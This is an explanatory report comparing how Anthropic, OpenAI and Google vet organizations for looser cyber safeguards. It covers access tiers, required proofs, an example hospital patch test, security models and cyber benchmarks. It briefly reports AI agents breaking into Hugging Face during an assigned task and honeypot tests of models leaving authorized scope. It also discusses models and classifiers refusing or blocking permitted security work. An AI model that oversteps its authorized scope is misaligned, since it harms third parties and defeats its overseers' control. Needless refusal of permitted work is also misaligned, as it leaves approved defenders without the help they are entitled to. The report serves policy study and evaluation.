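Anthropic's safeguards cover both dual-use work and activity that the company won't permit for anyone. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page that Anthropic has since replaced, defined prohibited activity as work that is almost always malicious and has little or no defensive value, such as writing ransomware or copying data out of a network on a massive scale. It defined high-risk dual-use activity as work with legitimate defensive purposes, and its examples were exploiting vulnerabilities and developing offensive tools. Anthropic blocked both by default, and approval lifted the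 blocks only on the dual-use work.

The current rules keep this division but describe prohibited uses mostly by the harm they cause. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and election interference, along with the extortion and mass data destruction mentioned earlier. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, which is sensible but doesn't catch attackers who hide their intent.

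Describing harms makes it easier to allow realistic tests of dangerous systems. Under Specialized Access, the highest tier, an organization may attack power grids or flight systems with their owners' authorization, but it may not cause physical damage. A tester could presumably show that an intruder could reach a circuit breaker's controls, but would have to stop before cutting off anyone's electricity.

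Denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system so that its users can't reach it, are harder to classify under this division. They have a defensive use, since companies sometimes hire people to test their systems this way. Anthropic prohibits them anyway, perhaps because a mistake could take down a service that many other people depend on.

Approved users still run into blocks on work that their tier permits, partly because permitted and prohibited requests can look alike. An analyst who takes apart ransomware to write a detection rule will paste in much of the same code as a criminal who wants to improve it. A red team that imitates data theft will ask for tools resembling those used in real theft. A classifier set to catch more criminals will therefore also block more analysts and red teams.

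Small error rates add up when an agent does the work, because one job may involve many requests. If a classifier wrongly blocked 1% of permitted requests and the errors were independent, a job of 100 permitted requests would have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finishing without a false block. The 1% is hypothetical, because Anthropic acknowledges false blocks but doesn't give a rate.

The model itself may also refuse permitted work, regardless of the classifier. OpenAI has kept some blocks on its most specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber. The model's launch post describes measures for detecting misuse and blocking high-risk activity.

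Some blocks that look like errors are caused by mistakes in the setup. Anthropic ties approval to one organization's account, so an employee who signs in through a personal account gets the ordinary safeguards. An administrator may have forgotten to assign the permission, or the task may require a higher access tier. In an older help page, Anthropic told users to check the account and the type of activity before appealing.

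### The same test under different settings

Suppose a hospital's web server has a publicly known flaw, and the software's maker has released an update. An administrator copies the server to an isolated machine that the hospital owns. They want a small exploit to confirm that the copy is vulnerable and, after installing the update, to check that the exploit no longer works. The developers' descriptions suggest the following results, though a model's answer can vary with the wording of the request.

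| Setting | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Public GPT-6 Astra | Reviews the code and helps with the patch, but refuses to write the exploit |
| Public Claude models | Help with the patch, but a classifier may interrupt the exploit work |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Helps check the patch without outer screening, but may still refuse to write the exploit |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | Probably writes the exploit and helps run it before and after the update |
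| GPT-6 Cyber | Should do the whole task, if the hospital has the extra approval |
| Claude with Defense Access | Should help validate the flaw, with some risk of a false block |
| Claude with Red Team Access | Should also help develop a new exploit if no published one works |
| Claude Security on Mythos 5 | Reports flaws in the source code and suggests fixes, but gives no exploit |

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the broadly released version of Astra would decline to create proof-of-concept exploits, which are small programs that show a flaw is real. It declines these requests as a matter of policy.

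Daybreak Blue is the hardest setting to predict. OpenAI lists patch validation among its uses, which covers the administrator's second run. But testing the server after the update still requires an exploit, and Sol often refuses to write one. The administrator might do better by asking for a harmless check, such as a request that makes an unpatched server return a telltale error. GPT-6 Cyber should not need this workaround, because its stated purposes include reproducing a flaw in an authorized test environment and verifying a fix.

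With Claude, the result also depends on the administrator's workspace. Defense Access covers the validation in the hospital's approved workspace, but the public safeguards apply if the administrator sends the same request from a workspace without the permission.

Claude Security would help only if the hospital had the server software's source code. Even then, it could identify the flaw and suggest a fix, but the administrator would need another way to show that the attack worked before the update and failed after it.

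## Who can join and what each access tier permits

The hospital in that example could plausibly apply to all three programs because it is an organization that defends its own systems. An administrator who applied alone would have fewer options. Anthropic and OpenAI accept individuals for defensive work but reserve penetration testing and exploit development for organizations. Google describes no way for an individual to apply.

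The table compares the rules that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by early December 2026.

| Program and tier | Who may apply | Evidence | Permitted tasks | Seat limit | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business check, description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, vulnerability validation | None by default | Target of two days |
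| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | The same, plus proof of security testing work | Penetration testing, red teaming, development of exploits and attack tools | 75 | Target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | Authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks | Attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | 25 | No target |
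| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Identity check for individuals; organizations may have to describe their work and capabilities | Code review, vulnerability triage, malware analysis, incident response, patch validation | None published | None published |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Stronger verification, with no published list of proofs | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development, vulnerability research | None published | None published |
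| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Organizations with Daybreak Red | Separate approval and a verified security setup | Finding and validating exploitable flaws | None published | None published |
| Google, Fairwind | Governments, providers of critical services, other Google Cloud customers, security companies | Background check on the organization | Threat simulation, reverse engineering, malware analysis | None published | "As soon as we can" |

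### Anthropic's three tiers

Any paid Claude plan is enough for Defense Access. Anthropic recommends the tier for most of a company's security staff and for developers who do some security work. Individuals such as open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can also apply, but their approval covers only themselves. Anthropic can aim to decide in two days partly because it doesn't ask for evidence of skill or past work. In early October, the target for the whole program was seven business days.

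An organization needs a developer account or the Enterprise plan to get Red Team Access. It can give the tier to at most 75 people, all from the team named in its application. Anthropic warns that high demand is slowing its review of applications. Applicants who qualify for Defense Access get it while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems, such as power grids or the networks that move money between banks. They must also explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organization. Anthropic moved the members of Project Glasswing into this tier without requiring new approval for current models, so some organizations qualified under older criteria.

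The October merger changed what new members may do. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) is an approval email from September, when the program had a single level. It lists basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work as activities that Anthropic would no longer block by default on the recipient's account. New applicants need Red Team Access for penetration testing and red teaming, but Defense Access includes the Mythos models, which the single level did not. Individuals who join now therefore get a stronger model for a narrower set of tasks, while earlier members keep their old terms on the older models.

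### Proofs for Red Team Access

Anthropic asks for different proofs depending on who is applying.

| Applicant | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of the organization's security program; the team's name, lead and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and one proof of skill |
| Government red team | The same, without proof of a security program |
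| Testing firm | One of these in the firm's own name: status as a CVE Numbering Authority, full membership of FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or an accreditation such as CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those | Business registration at least a year old; public information about its testing services; at least two testers with offensive security certifications; and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |

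To prove that its organization has a security program, an in-house team can submit the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, or a SOC 2 Type II report. Outside auditors issue the last two after examining a company's security practices. A paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year also counts. Operators of critical infrastructure may instead cite a security duty that applies to their sector, and they must supply their listing in the sector's registry.

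An in-house or government team can show its skill by submitting its members' certifications, published research or conference talks, or a redacted report of an internal test. OSCP, one certification Anthropic accepts, has a practical exam in which candidates break into a set of machines.

Testing firms can get access more easily if they have any public standing. They might be a CVE Numbering Authority, which can assign numbers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, or a member of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Few small firms are either. A CVE credit is much easier to get, because the catalogue only has to name the firm as the finder of a flaw. One recent credit can replace all four proofs that Anthropic would otherwise ask for from a smaller firm, though meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

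These proofs would have hindered the company that secretly bought Cobalt Strike for the Conti gang, if that company had no history of security testing. A gang could register a company, wait a year and easily forge a redacted test report, but it would have more trouble finding two certified testers willing to lend their names. Anthropic also prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. However, a front company that buys or takes over a real testing firm would inherit all of its proofs.

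Approval for any tier covers only work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure, including independent bug bounty research. A firm that works for clients needs a separate approval for each service or product, and can apply only after joining. Anthropic aims to decide on those applications in about a week.

### Why Anthropic may refuse

In October Anthropic published the reasons an organization might not get access. Anthropic may be unable to confirm the applicant's identity, or the applicant may not meet the tier's requirements. An organization may also be ineligible if its main business isn't defense.

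The other grounds concern what might happen to the access after approval. Anthropic considers the laws and regulations where an organization operates, the risk that someone diverts the capabilities to another use, and the risk that someone compels the organization to provide access. For example, a government might order a local company to run the model on its behalf, though Anthropic names no countries. An honest company with excellent security could still be refused because of the risk from its government.

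It is also more cautious about organizations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. It does not ban them outright, and the word "primarily" leaves room for a security company with a few such clients.

Anthropic's current help page no longer lists these grounds. The company may have dropped some of them, or it may only have shortened the page. Anthropic still says that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval for Red Team Access, so applicants who meet them but are rejected now have less information about why.

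Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models now gives security companies an advantage, as talent, data and infrastructure already did. A testing firm that fails Anthropic's review can keep using the public models, but it may have to compete with firms whose models will write exploits.

### OpenAI's path from identity checks to Daybreak

OpenAI's first checks for individuals mostly verified identity. In the February 2026 pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber, individuals passed an automated identity check to get fewer interruptions, and a limited set of organizations got more permissive models. In April, OpenAI added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defense and reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tier. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) promised "clear, objective criteria" for access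 and checks that would be automated over time, because OpenAI wanted to avoid deciding arbitrarily who could use the models for legitimate work.

By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 either triggered a block or offered safer help, such as a scanner to check which version was installed. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote a deliberately vulnerable server and an exploit to run against it.

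The user then asked each model to run a harmless command on a live website through the same flaw. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack and ran it successfully on the vulnerable practice server. Nothing in the request showed that the website's owner had agreed, so OpenAI was relying on its vetting of the user.

Trusted access still blocked credential theft, stealth and persistence (staying on a machine after breaking in). Red teams use all three when they simulate a real intruder, so many would have needed GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI initially offered to defenders of critical infrastructure.

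Approved organizations had mostly used the models on systems they owned or had permission to test, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). In June, OpenAI let security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in products and services for their customers. By then it had partnerships with EU institutions and seven countries, including Japan, France and Australia.

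In August OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red and described both as available to approved individuals and organizations. By November it had closed Red to individual applicants. OpenAI says some individuals may have Red as an exception, but nobody can apply for an exception.

### Daybreak's current rules

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key. At a company, any employee can start the application, but an administrator must submit it. One approval covers both the company's own software and its use of ChatGPT and Codex. Governments use a separate form. OpenAI warns that buying a contract doesn't guarantee access.

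OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the planned use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor is hard to reconcile with April's promise of objective criteria. It seems to favor a maintainer of widely used software, or a vendor with thousands of customers, over an equally competent team that protects one small company. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't publish a list of accepted proofs, so a testing firm can't easily judge before applying how likely it is to get Red.

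Blue loosens the safeguards on the Sol and Luna versions of GPT-6 and on earlier general-purpose models such as GPT-5.5, but on its own it doesn't loosen them on OpenAI's newest models. Blue users get looser safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models only if their organization also has Red. Looser safeguards on the GPT-6.2 models require Red itself. In November OpenAI said it was working on extending the looser safeguards on Astra to Blue customers.

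Anthropic is now more open to individuals than OpenAI, the reverse of April. An independent researcher can use Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 with looser safeguards for defensive work, while OpenAI offers individuals looser safeguards only on older or smaller models.

Every organization with Red can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval, and OpenAI checks the organization's security setup before turning the model on. OpenAI hasn't published the criteria for this approval. Turning on Red in the settings doesn't grant it, so a company could pass OpenAI's stricter review and still have only the older model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

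### Google's Fairwind Program

Google DeepMind aims Fairwind at high-priority defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Flynn described the members more broadly as a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. Google has no published tiers, but only some partners get its "Gemini for cyber" models, and it doesn't explain how it chooses them. Fairwind had more than 650 partners at launch, but the number who can use Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber may therefore be smaller.

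Partners with access to the model can run it inside CodeMender, so they don't have to build their own software to guide it through finding and fixing flaws. Any dual-use work must serve defense or academic research. Google's list of permitted tasks doesn't mention exploit development. The list only gives examples, so exploit development may still be allowed, but a red team would need to ask before relying on Fairwind for it.

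Google restricts the model to a partner's internal cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams. A programmer who does occasional security work could qualify for Anthropic's Defense Access but probably not for Google's program.

Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team. Google sends those without one to the instructions for new Cloud customers, which suggests that applicants must first become customers. Google doesn't list the documents it accepts for its background check or the findings that would disqualify an applicant.

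### Buying through a cloud company

Amazon and Microsoft sell some of these models through their cloud services, but the developer still decides who gets the looser safeguards. Amazon's cloud business offers Daybreak Blue and Red on its Bedrock service only to customers OpenAI has already approved (AWS, 2026). On Microsoft's Foundry service, a customer deploys a Claude model, links its Microsoft cloud subscription and then applies to Anthropic. Google runs Fairwind for its own models and also sells Claude under Anthropic's rules.

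A company whose application is refused can't get access by buying through another seller, and buying that way may involve a longer wait. On the cloud services, access to Mythos starts about five business days after Anthropic approves the customer. Users of some coding tools and other apps built on Claude can also apply to Anthropic, but not for Specialized Access.

### Four hard cases

At Anthropic, a bug bounty hunter who works alone would get Defense Access, even if they need to develop exploits, because individuals can't apply for a higher tier. Under Defense Access, Claude may help validate a vulnerability by showing that the flaw is real, but developing a full exploit requires Red Team Access. The hunter wouldn't need approval for client work, because Anthropic counts independent bug bounty research as internal use.

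The hunter might have a better chance by forming a company. Anthropic requires two certified testers only from firms that lack stronger proof, such as a recent CVE credit in the company's name. A one-person company with that credit could therefore qualify for Red Team Access under the written rules if it also met the security requirements, but Anthropic might still decide to treat it as an individual.

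At OpenAI, the hunter would get Blue, again because of the rule on individuals. The React example suggests that Blue might be enough to exploit a published flaw on a practice server. More advanced requests would probably fail, as nearly all did in OpenAI's own test of Blue. Fairwind has not published a way for the hunter to get access.

A two-person testing firm has a better chance. Anthropic would consider it for Red Team Access if the firm is at least a year old, both partners hold certifications, and it can supply public information about its services and a recent redacted report. If only one partner is certified and the firm has no CVE credit or other stronger proof, it would get Defense Access. Either way, it couldn't use Claude's looser safeguards for clients until Anthropic also approved its testing as a managed service. If Anthropic met its target times for both approvals, the firm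 would wait about three weeks for Red Team Access and permission to serve clients.

OpenAI's rules are less clear for this firm. OpenAI lets members test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, which describes most penetration testing, but it also limits Daybreak to internal use and forbids extending it to customers. The safer route is the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), approved partners can use Blue or Red for client work, including penetration tests, but must keep access to the model themselves. Named partners include consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG and specialists such as SpecterOps. OpenAI gives no minimum size, but a firm of two may struggle to show that it strengthens the wider ecosystem. Google could admit the firm as a security partner, though its stated priorities make that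 unlikely.

A power company would usually get Defense Access. Anthropic says this tier suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and that running such infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify anyone for Specialized Access, the highest tier. An in-house red team could get Red Team Access with its sector registry listing and the other required proofs. That would presumably cover a test of the company's office network, but an attack on the systems that control the grid falls under Specialized Access and its review with the US government. Any outside testers the company hires have to apply for their own access.

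OpenAI would probably start the power company on Blue and could approve its red team for Red. Fairwind also suits the company because Google prioritizes defenders of essential services, but the company would probably have to be a Google Cloud customer.

A contractor for an intelligence agency is the hardest applicant to classify. Under the criteria Anthropic published in October, a contractor that works mainly for the agency would face extra caution, while one with a single such contract might not. Either would also need approval for client work. Anthropic accepts government red teams, so an agency that wants to test its own networks might find it easier to apply directly than to send its contractor.

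OpenAI has published no rule on intelligence customers. The contractor would apply as a company, and OpenAI could consider the contractor's clients when weighing risk. Google has similar discretion because it checks an applicant's record of ethical operations.

The purpose of the work may determine whether it is allowed before any of these judgments are needed. If the agency wants the contractor to test the agency's own network, the work could fit all three programs because the owner has given permission. None of the programs allows the contractor to break into a foreign government's network, because the owner of that network hasn't agreed.

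## Security models and agents released only to selected partners

An organization that passes a developer's checks may get a general-purpose model with its cyber blocks lifted, a model with extra training for security work, or an agent built around a model. The name doesn't always show which of these it is. For example, "Daybreak Red" is an access tier, but OpenAI also uses the name in a model alias that sends requests to its default security model.

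### General models, security models and agents

Some models are released only to selected partners even though they weren't built specifically for security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, which was never put on general release, as a general-purpose model and attributes its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. OpenAI, by contrast, makes its Cyber models by training a general model further, partly to improve its security skills and partly to make it refuse less.

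An agent is software that lets a model work through a job in many steps. It gives the model tools, such as a way to run code, and feeds the results back so that the model can choose its next step. A security agent might read a company's code, guess where a flaw is, test the guess and write a patch.

The same agent can often run different models. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs the company's public models, but approved customers can also use GPT-6 Cyber in it, according to Riley. Before GPT-6 Cyber's release, *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to pair the model with a security product, much as it pairs its GPT models with ChatGPT.

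| Class | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model with cyber blocks reduced or removed | GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon for Fairwind partners |
| Model with extra security training | GPT-5.4-Cyber, GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-5.6-Cyber, GPT-6 Cyber | – | Sec-Gemini, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber |
| Agent or product | Codex Security, formerly Aardvark | Claude Security | Big Sleep, CodeMender |

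Google joined the top row only recently. It launched Fairwind without naming any safeguard it would relax. Shao reported in November that Google had begun giving vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon, a frontier model, without its cyber guardrails. Google had previously emphasized a light, cheap model that could scan large codebases repeatedly, probably Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber.

### OpenAI's Cyber models

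OpenAI released four security models in 2026, each built on a newer general model than the last.

| Model | Release | What changed | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April | Refused less than GPT-5.4 and added reverse engineering | Highest tier of Trusted Access for Cyber |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Preview in May, full version in June | Scored higher than GPT-5.5 at reproducing and exploiting flaws | Defenders of critical infrastructure, then other verified defenders |
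| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August | Gained extra training in finding zero-days and building exploit chains | Approved Daybreak Red customers |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November | Learned to stay within authorized scope | A select group of Daybreak Red customers |

Reverse engineering means working out what a finished program does without its source code. Malware analysts depend on it because they rarely have the source code for the malware they study. In April, OpenAI presented reverse engineering as one of the main reasons to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, along with its lower refusal rate.

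OpenAI also tried to control what GPT-6 Cyber does when nobody stops it. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI's ExploitGym Honeypot test recreates that situation by giving a model a difficult assignment and placing it among services that are easy to break into but off limits.

Riley reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, and in none of the runs where OpenAI added safety instructions. But OpenAI had already used a honeypot test on GPT-6 Astra, the general model on which GPT-6 Cyber is built, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from Astra rather than the extra security training.

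OpenAI said at launch that all Daybreak Red customers would get GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks, but in early December its rules still required a separate approval. OpenAI also opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer in November and set up a Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic has mostly changed who can use its Mythos models rather than producing a separate security version. The public learned of Mythos in March 2026, when Fortune reported on internal documents and a draft announcement that Anthropic had accidentally exposed. According to Nolan, the draft described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing.

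Mythos 5 was its successor. Benchmark results published in June compared it with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic wrote in August that only a small group of organizations had direct access to Mythos 5, but that more customers could now benefit from it through Claude Security's scans.

In October, Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in all three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program and promised to add later models too. It has since added Mythos 5.2.

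Many Glasswing members used the general model to write patches and check new code before release, as well as to find flaws. Anthropic also suggested using it to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. These jobs need broad programming ability, which is a reason to give defenders a strong general model even if a security model is better at exploits.

### How Project Glasswing worked

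Anthropic chose Glasswing's members largely because their software is important. At launch, it named eleven outside partners, including Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Some members had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

Members could use the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their code, test finished programs without access to the source code, secure laptops and other devices, and run penetration tests. Members were to share what they learned with one another where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

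Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations were joining the program, for a total of about 200. The new group came from more than 15 countries and included industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model, so fewer than 200 may have had access at first. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

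Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing members this way makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible through a small program. When a software vendor fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits, even if they have never used Mythos. But the fix doesn't help a small hospital that has misconfigured its network or doesn't install updates, and a hospital that size was unlikely to get access to Mythos to check its own systems.

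The program also gave its members a head start. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that defenders with the best closed models have time to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic estimated in June that many other AI companies would have models comparable to Mythos within six to 12 months.

Justin Beals, chief executive of the security startup Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE that a controlled rollout was "the right instinct" but that the approved organizations would become valuable targets. Beals wanted them to be checked continuously and wanted more transparency that outsiders could verify. Anthropic's entry requirements partly address the security concern, but a company that was secure when it joined may not remain secure.

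Anthropic thought access needed to be much wider. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and Glasswing's 200 members were far less than 1% of that number. Anthropic began giving other security teams some of what it had built for members, including a tool that helps a model decide which parts of a codebase to scan first.

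In April, Anthropic also suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large projects of this kind. But it kept control when it merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program in October.

### Security agents from Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team that looks for zero-day flaws, jointly built Big Sleep, an agent that searches software for unknown flaws. Google runs the agent itself and reports what it finds, so outsiders get the fixes without using Big Sleep. Google makes CodeMender, which also repairs flaws, available to Fairwind partners.

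Google introduced Sec-Gemini, an experimental security version of its Gemini model, in April 2025 and offered it free to selected organizations and researchers. Fairwind partners now get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber or Gemini 4 Argon if Google approves them for those models.

OpenAI started Aardvark as a private test in October 2025 and later renamed it Codex Security. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, the tool looks for serious flaws in a codebase, checks them automatically and proposes fixes. OpenAI released a preview in March 2026 and an updated plugin in June. The plugin can also trace how an attacker might reach a flaw and sort through reports from other scanners or bug bounty hunters.

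By June, Codex Security had scanned tens of thousands of codebases, so it was no longer limited to a few partners. A person still reviews its patches.

### What the benchmarks measure

CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench test different stages of an attack. Suppose an image viewer has a known flaw that makes it crash when it opens a certain malformed file. A CyberGym task gives the model the viewer's code and a description of the flaw, and the model must create a file that triggers the crash. A crash proves the flaw exists but doesn't give an attacker control of the computer.

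In ExploitGym, which tests the next step, the model receives an input that triggers a flaw and must develop it into an exploit that runs code of the attacker's choice. The benchmark has 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 and in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers.

ExploitBench requires a model to produce a full exploit of a flaw in V8. OpenAI says it is harder than ExploitGym because more of the software's protections stay on and the model gets less information about the flaw. In the standard version, the model has 300 turns, and in each turn it can take an action and see the result.

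All three benchmarks use known flaws, which a model may remember from its training. To reduce that problem, OpenAI made a version of ExploitBench based on flaws from June to August 2026. On that version, Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, noze reported. Memory may explain part of Astra's drop, but the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. During the test, Astra found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI reported to the maintainers.

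### Where the specialized models win and lose

Neowin reported these scores when OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. SEC-bench Pro is another security benchmark.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | 83.8% |
| ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% | Not reported |
| SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% | Not reported |

GPT-5.5-Cyber improved most over GPT-5.5 on exploit tasks. It completed about 50% more ExploitGym tasks but gained less than four percentage points on CyberGym, where GPT-5.5 had less room to improve. Some of the ExploitGym gain could come from fewer refusals, because a model that declines to write an exploit fails the task regardless of its skill. Mythos 5, which is not specialized for security, came within two points of GPT-5.5-Cyber on CyberGym.

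GPT-5.6-Cyber outscored Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym in August, but these results can't be compared with the June scores because OpenAI had built a new internal version of the benchmark by August.

GPT-5.6-Cyber also did better than Sol on OpenAI's test of finding zero-days. In that test, a model gets the current release of an open-source project and must write exploits with the greatest possible impact, then describe what it found. OpenAI scores the severity of the flaws, the quality of the description and whether the model judged the severity correctly.

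GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports may not fully explain why it scored below Sol on the exercise in finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI also graded write-ups in the zero-day test, where GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher. The exercise uses a repository with at least one known flaw and also gives points for severe findings and a working exploit. It may weight the report differently from the zero-day test, or Sol may be better at parts of the search.

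Sol's lead on ExploitBench under the standard 300-turn limit narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. Sol also used tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, more efficiently in the standard setting. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length, so it may need more time to reach the same result, and it is more expensive for customers who pay by the token. OpenAI ran Sol with Daybreak Blue for this test. Sol declines nearly all the requests on OpenAI's test of advanced security prompts, but its refusals evidently didn't stop it from leading on ExploitBench. Whether Sol will do a task may depend heavily on how the task is worded and set up.

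### Government and independent evaluations

AISI has tested several of the general models on a suite of 95 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and web attacks. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

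GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is small and could be due to chance. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards, within weeks of Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Glasswing's members therefore had little or no advantage in raw model ability over approved users of GPT-5.5, at least on these tasks.

AISI also simulates whole attacks. One simulation, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to break into a company's network and take it over. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and GPT-5.5 then finished it in two of 10 attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished it in seven of 10.

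Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports AISI's later finding that Mythos 5 and Sol could each consistently take over a simulated corporate network. AISI estimated that the same attacks would take human experts several working days. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, no model had yet completed the institute's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI didn't know whether this was the start of a faster trend.

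Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, worked with OpenAI to evaluate Astra. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws, so a model may have to find a zero-day to succeed. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, according to the company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
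|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels poorly predict how well the models did. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The totals are more informative, with Astra solving about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol.

Some successes also depended on the test conditions. Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. A real attacker would need another flaw to escape the sandbox. Astra also found a flaw in a widely used database that could let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it.

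Astra improved much less at evasion, which Irregular tests separately from network attacks and exploit writing. It succeeded in 52% of attempts, compared with 51% for Sol. A red team testing whether a client's staff can spot an intruder might therefore gain less from Astra than a team looking for flaws.

Irregular's tests also suggest that a new general model can add more than specialized training does. Riley reported that Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to Astra, but better on long tasks with many steps. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

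According to Shao, OpenAI's researchers wrote working exploits for more than five times as many Linux flaws with GPT-6 Cyber as they had with Sol in July. The comparison doesn't show how much the specialized training helped, because GPT-6 Cyber is also built on the stronger Astra. For customers who already have Astra with looser safeguards, the better reason to apply for GPT-6 Cyber may be that they need an agent to carry out long jobs without leaving the authorized scope.

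## Vetted access as a condition for releasing a model

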